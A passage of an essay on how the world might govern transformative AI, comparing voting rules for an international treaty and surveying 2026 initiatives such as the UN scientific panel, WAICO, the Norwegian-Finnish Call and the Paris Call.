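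If votes were weighted by compute, the United States could decide every simple-majority vote alone, and China's 15% would never make a difference. China could block a motion by itself only if passing it required more than 85% of the vote, because the United States and the rest of the world together have 85%. The International Monetary Fund works somewhat similarly, with votes that depend mostly on the money each member contributes. Its biggest decisions need 85%, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them alone.

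Under unanimity, if each of the 193 governments had a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that all would agree would be 14%. Negotiators usually have to weaken a text until the least willing government can accept it. Still, the power to refuse can protect countries that others would ignore. AllAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* describes how African ministers at the 1999 World Trade Organization talks in Seattle objected to a few major economies settling key texts among themselves. The ministers refused to join the consensus, and the talks collapsed.

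A small club can start quickly because its founders choose one another, and it can then penalize countries that stay out. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. An AI club could withhold chips from nonmembers, as the two-member council in MIRI's draft ban would. Countries that joined later would have to accept terms they hadn't helped write.

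### Legitimacy and compliance

A decision has *legitimacy* if people have good reason to accept it even when they voted against it, and *compliance* if those who have to act on it do so.

Giving each state or each person an equal vote has the best claim to legitimacy, but it would do little to make the two builders comply with the motion. The majority would have some leverage because it would include the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies supply the builders. But those two countries would bear most of the burden of enforcing the majority's decision.

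Voting by compute improves compliance, but only by the country that wins the vote. If the United States outvoted China, China would have little more reason to obey than if Tuvalu had outvoted it. The rest of the world would also have to follow decisions made by the country endangering it.

The people at risk from transformative AI live in 193 countries, but most of the chips are in two, so a decision rule that gives more weight to the people at risk gives less to the countries with the chips. Requiring unanimity comes closest to satisfying both, because every government that has to comply has agreed. But it rarely produces a decision, and developers can keep building in the meantime.

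Some treaties combine two rules. When members of the Montreal Protocol can't agree on whether to tighten a limit, they can tighten it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of all states and the agreement of every country with more than a tenth of the world's compute. Both groups would then have reason to respect whatever passed, but either could block a proposal, so the motion above would still fail despite its 191 votes.

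A lot therefore depends on what happens when a vote fails. Deadlock suits the builders if large training runs are legal until governments ban them, but it suits everyone who would rather wait if the runs are illegal until both majorities permit them. The *Statement on Superintelligence* takes the second approach, with a prohibition that stays until its conditions are met. I think this is the better arrangement for a danger that nobody can undo, but the builders would first have to accept it, knowing that they would lose the advantage deadlock gives them.

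### What governments had set up by December 2026

None of the new international initiatives on AI has the power to pass anything like that motion.

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publish evidence |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Hold discussions |
| New Delhi declaration | About 90 countries and international organisations | Encourage voluntary cooperation |
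| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | Share technology, training and advice |
| Norwegian-Finnish Call | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Urge others to act |
| Paris Call | Six or nine governments and nine or ten companies | Record voluntary promises |

The UN General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In its first report, in July, the panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Their choice probably makes the panel easier for hostile governments to tolerate, but somebody else has to turn its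 findings into rules.

The Global Dialogue has the widest membership of any AI forum but no power to decide anything. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Guterres, 111 countries were joining an international discussion of AI for the first time. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

In more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A forum that gives each government one vote might therefore spend more effort on spreading AI than on restraining it, which is a reasonable priority for a latecomer country.

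The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration from the February 2026 AI summit. It is unusual for both to endorse such a declaration, but this one was fairly easy to accept because it focuses on access, skills and economic growth and is not binding.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the only one of the six based on a treaty between governments. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Five more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said, in remarks reported by the business outlet Yicai, that by 9 November WAICO had 38 founding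 members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

The 38 countries are a fifth of the UN's members, and those named in press reports alone have about 30% of the world's people, more than half of them in China. The original 29 included no G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Experts at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought few African countries had joined, though MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* counts ten. The experts also saw the organisation as more about appearances than clear commitments. It is meant to help members exchange technology, align their strategies and run joint research, according to the Russian outlet Klerk.ru, so a member that trained a dangerous model would face few consequences from it.

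The Norwegian-Finnish appeal, published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), goes further on safety. In it, 22 leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The 22 leaders represent 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed at the launch on 21 September, as did the head of the European Commission. Those countries have about 6% of the world's people. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and the leaders didn't specify any thresholds.

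Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The IAEA is a useful model because its board combines two of the rules above. All member countries elect 22 of the board's 35 members, and the other 13 get seats for their nuclear technology. In 2006 the board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where any enforcement depended on five countries with vetoes, all of which had nuclear weapons.

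### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is the only one of the six that companies signed too. Reports disagree about how many governments and companies signed. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten companies. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain to the governments. Those nine governments are France and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the longer list isn't good evidence that three more governments joined later.

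Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta didn't. The American treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but neither the American nor the Chinese government signed.

Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is valuable because most product rules don't apply until a company sells something. Governments acknowledged the need for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Such a law could help Mottley's Barbadian bank, but the signatories set no deadline for writing one.

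According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the text, but he told Global News that similar promises have failed before when no regulator followed up on them (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*).

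### What Washington and Beijing want

The American government objects to giving international bodies authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by such bodies to assert centralised control. In Geneva the American representative spoke about adoption, economic growth and preserving liberty. At home, the government relies on developers voluntarily giving it access to certain frontier models up to 30 days before release.

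The United States does cooperate with partners it has chosen. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and AI, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. On 15 November, the United States and nine of its partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on keeping sensitive technology from "hostile actors". The State Department reasoned that "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI, so the declaration is mostly about chips and ports rather than superintelligence as defined here.

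China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded the next day by calling AI "a shared asset of humanity" and criticising "exclusive groupings". President Xi Jinping had said in July that AI shouldn't be a "solo performance" by one country. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

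The Chinese position is more inclusive in membership. But the foreign ministry says WAICO focuses on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which could help Laos use AI without limiting what Chinese companies build. Neither government has offered other countries a vote that could stop its own developers.

The two governments announced a dialogue on AI on 26 September. The experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. A deal between them would have a far better chance of compliance than anything the other 191 member states could pass, but those states would have no vote on it.

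### Making it costly to ignore a majority

The scientific panel went ahead after the United States was outvoted, because it didn't need American permission to write reports. But a limit on AI training would work only if American companies obeyed it.

The majority could together make obedience a condition of doing business, which Barbados would struggle to do alone. The 191 countries other than the two builders produce more than half of the world's output, so a developer that skipped inspection could lose customers in Berlin, Lagos and São Paulo at once. The European Union already does something like this, since its AI Act covers companies that sell AI systems there, wherever they are based.

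Companies can respond by staying away, though. In 2024 Meta withheld some new AI models from the EU because it considered the rules unclear. The threat of losing products also puts pressure on regulators, and the EU has postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. American tariffs could make countries even more reluctant to regulate. More seriously, countries can't use market access to influence a company that builds a dangerous model and uses it only in its own laboratory, because the company isn't selling anything they could refuse to buy.

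### Votes in exchange for access

A latecomer country may care more about getting chips next year than about the wording of a safety rule. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official asked for affordable access to computing power and models, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups and also signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call, which makes sense for a country that can't tell which builder it will need.

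The new treaty on marine life in the high seas shows how countries compete for each other's votes. China, Chile and Belgium are competing to host its secretariat, and African governments have come under pressure to support one bid or another. Rules on sharing benefits from marine genetic resources need a three-quarters majority, so if all 104 members vote, 27 can block a rule. The 22 African members would need only five allies to do so, which makes even a very small country's vote worth seeking.

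Trading votes isn't always wrong. A government that gets clinics in return for its vote on where to put an office has probably served its people well. Trading a vote on a danger to everyone is worse, because the government keeps what it got in return while people in other countries share the risk.

For some decisions, including the choice of a host, the high-seas treaty uses a secret ballot if consensus fails. This makes votes harder to buy, because a government can't easily prove how it voted, but it also prevents citizens from finding out how their government voted on something that could kill them. A treaty could instead distribute aid by a published formula that ignores how recipients vote, so that donors have less to trade for votes. However, donors often give money to gain influence, so they might give less under such a formula.

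### People whose governments don't speak for them

Under every voting rule in the table, governments cast the votes, so India's government would vote on behalf of the Shompen even though it is building a port on their foraging grounds. Counting by population can make this problem worse, because a government then gets extra votes for people it mistreats.

Citizens' assemblies are one remedy. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time and expert advice, and ask them for recommendations. In 2021 a Global Assembly on climate change brought together 100 people from around the world, mostly online. A similar assembly on superintelligence could include farmers from villages where no one had heard of it, and explain it to them before asking for their opinion.

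A lottery represents the world's majority well but is likely to leave out small minorities. With 100 seats, each member would represent about 82 million people. There is about a one in 200 chance that any member would be Amish, and nobody could safely contact the Sentinelese to invite them. Reserving seats for minorities would help, but someone would have to choose which minorities get them. Whoever picks the experts would also have a lot of influence, particularly because many AI experts work for AI companies.

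Governments can also ignore the results. Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate assembly "without filter", but he rejected some and parliament weakened others. Ireland's assembly had more success. It recommended relaxing the country's abortion laws in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. A global assembly would be weaker than either, because there is no world parliament to receive its proposals and no world electorate to vote on them. It might be most useful for deciding what a treaty's inspectors should ask, or for showing governments what their people would accept after hearing the arguments.

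### Companies outside the vote

In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) reviews a book on global AI governance that, by his count, uses the word "we" more than 400 times. He objects that this "we" hides who has power. A few companies make many of the decisions about what to build, how fast to build it, which safeguards to use and when to release it. States have power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves.

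The power to limit AI companies is very unevenly shared. In 2026, the American government held up the release of Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which Kenya couldn't have done. If Kenya votes for a limit on an American company, the limit usually has no effect until the American government acts on it.

One response is to include companies in the talks, as in Paris. In July, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, also helped launch a commission that includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. A company that has helped write a rule may be more willing to follow it and can point out where it wouldn't work. But the company also gets a chance to weaken the rule, and it can still decline to join if it dislikes the result, as Google and Meta did. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory while opposing specific proposals.

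Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, would rather use existing law. He told the news agency AWP, in a report cash.ch published as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that people are losing control of the companies, not the technology. A world treaty would take years, he said, but the EU and the American government could already enforce their laws on AI and hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

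He may well be right about fines for ordinary recklessness, but they would deter less if executives believed superintelligence would make their company richer than any government. His plan also relies on the American authorities to prosecute some of their country's most valuable companies, so everyone else's safety would again depend on one government.

### Talks that take longer than models

The UN panel found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. The second session of the Global Dialogue will open ten months after the first. At that rate of growth, agents will be able to handle tasks 2.7 to 5.7 times as large at the second session as at the first. The high-seas treaty took effect 31 months after governments adopted it in June 2023. Over 31 months, the same rate would make the tasks roughly 20 to 200 times as large.

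Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis. The League of Nations was founded after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If governments drafted an AI treaty now and kept it ready for the first serious AI accident, they would avoid some of that delay. They might still spend months arguing about whose model had caused the accident, and the accident could be too large to recover from.

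A treaty can also let its members change its limits quickly. When members of the Montreal Protocol tighten the limit on a chemical it already covers, the new limit normally binds all of them after six months, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it again. An AI treaty could let a technical body lower the training limit in the same way. But the faster that body could act, the less time a government would have to consult its own people, and a builder that kept losing votes might leave the treaty.

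The thresholds in the Norwegian-Finnish Call would make states meet sooner, though they wouldn't speed up the making of rules. States would meet when a model reached a certain ability, regardless of the diplomatic calendar. Somebody would have to choose the abilities, test for them and report the result. The developer would usually know first, and if it used the model only inside its own laboratory and told nobody, governments might not find out that they were supposed to meet.
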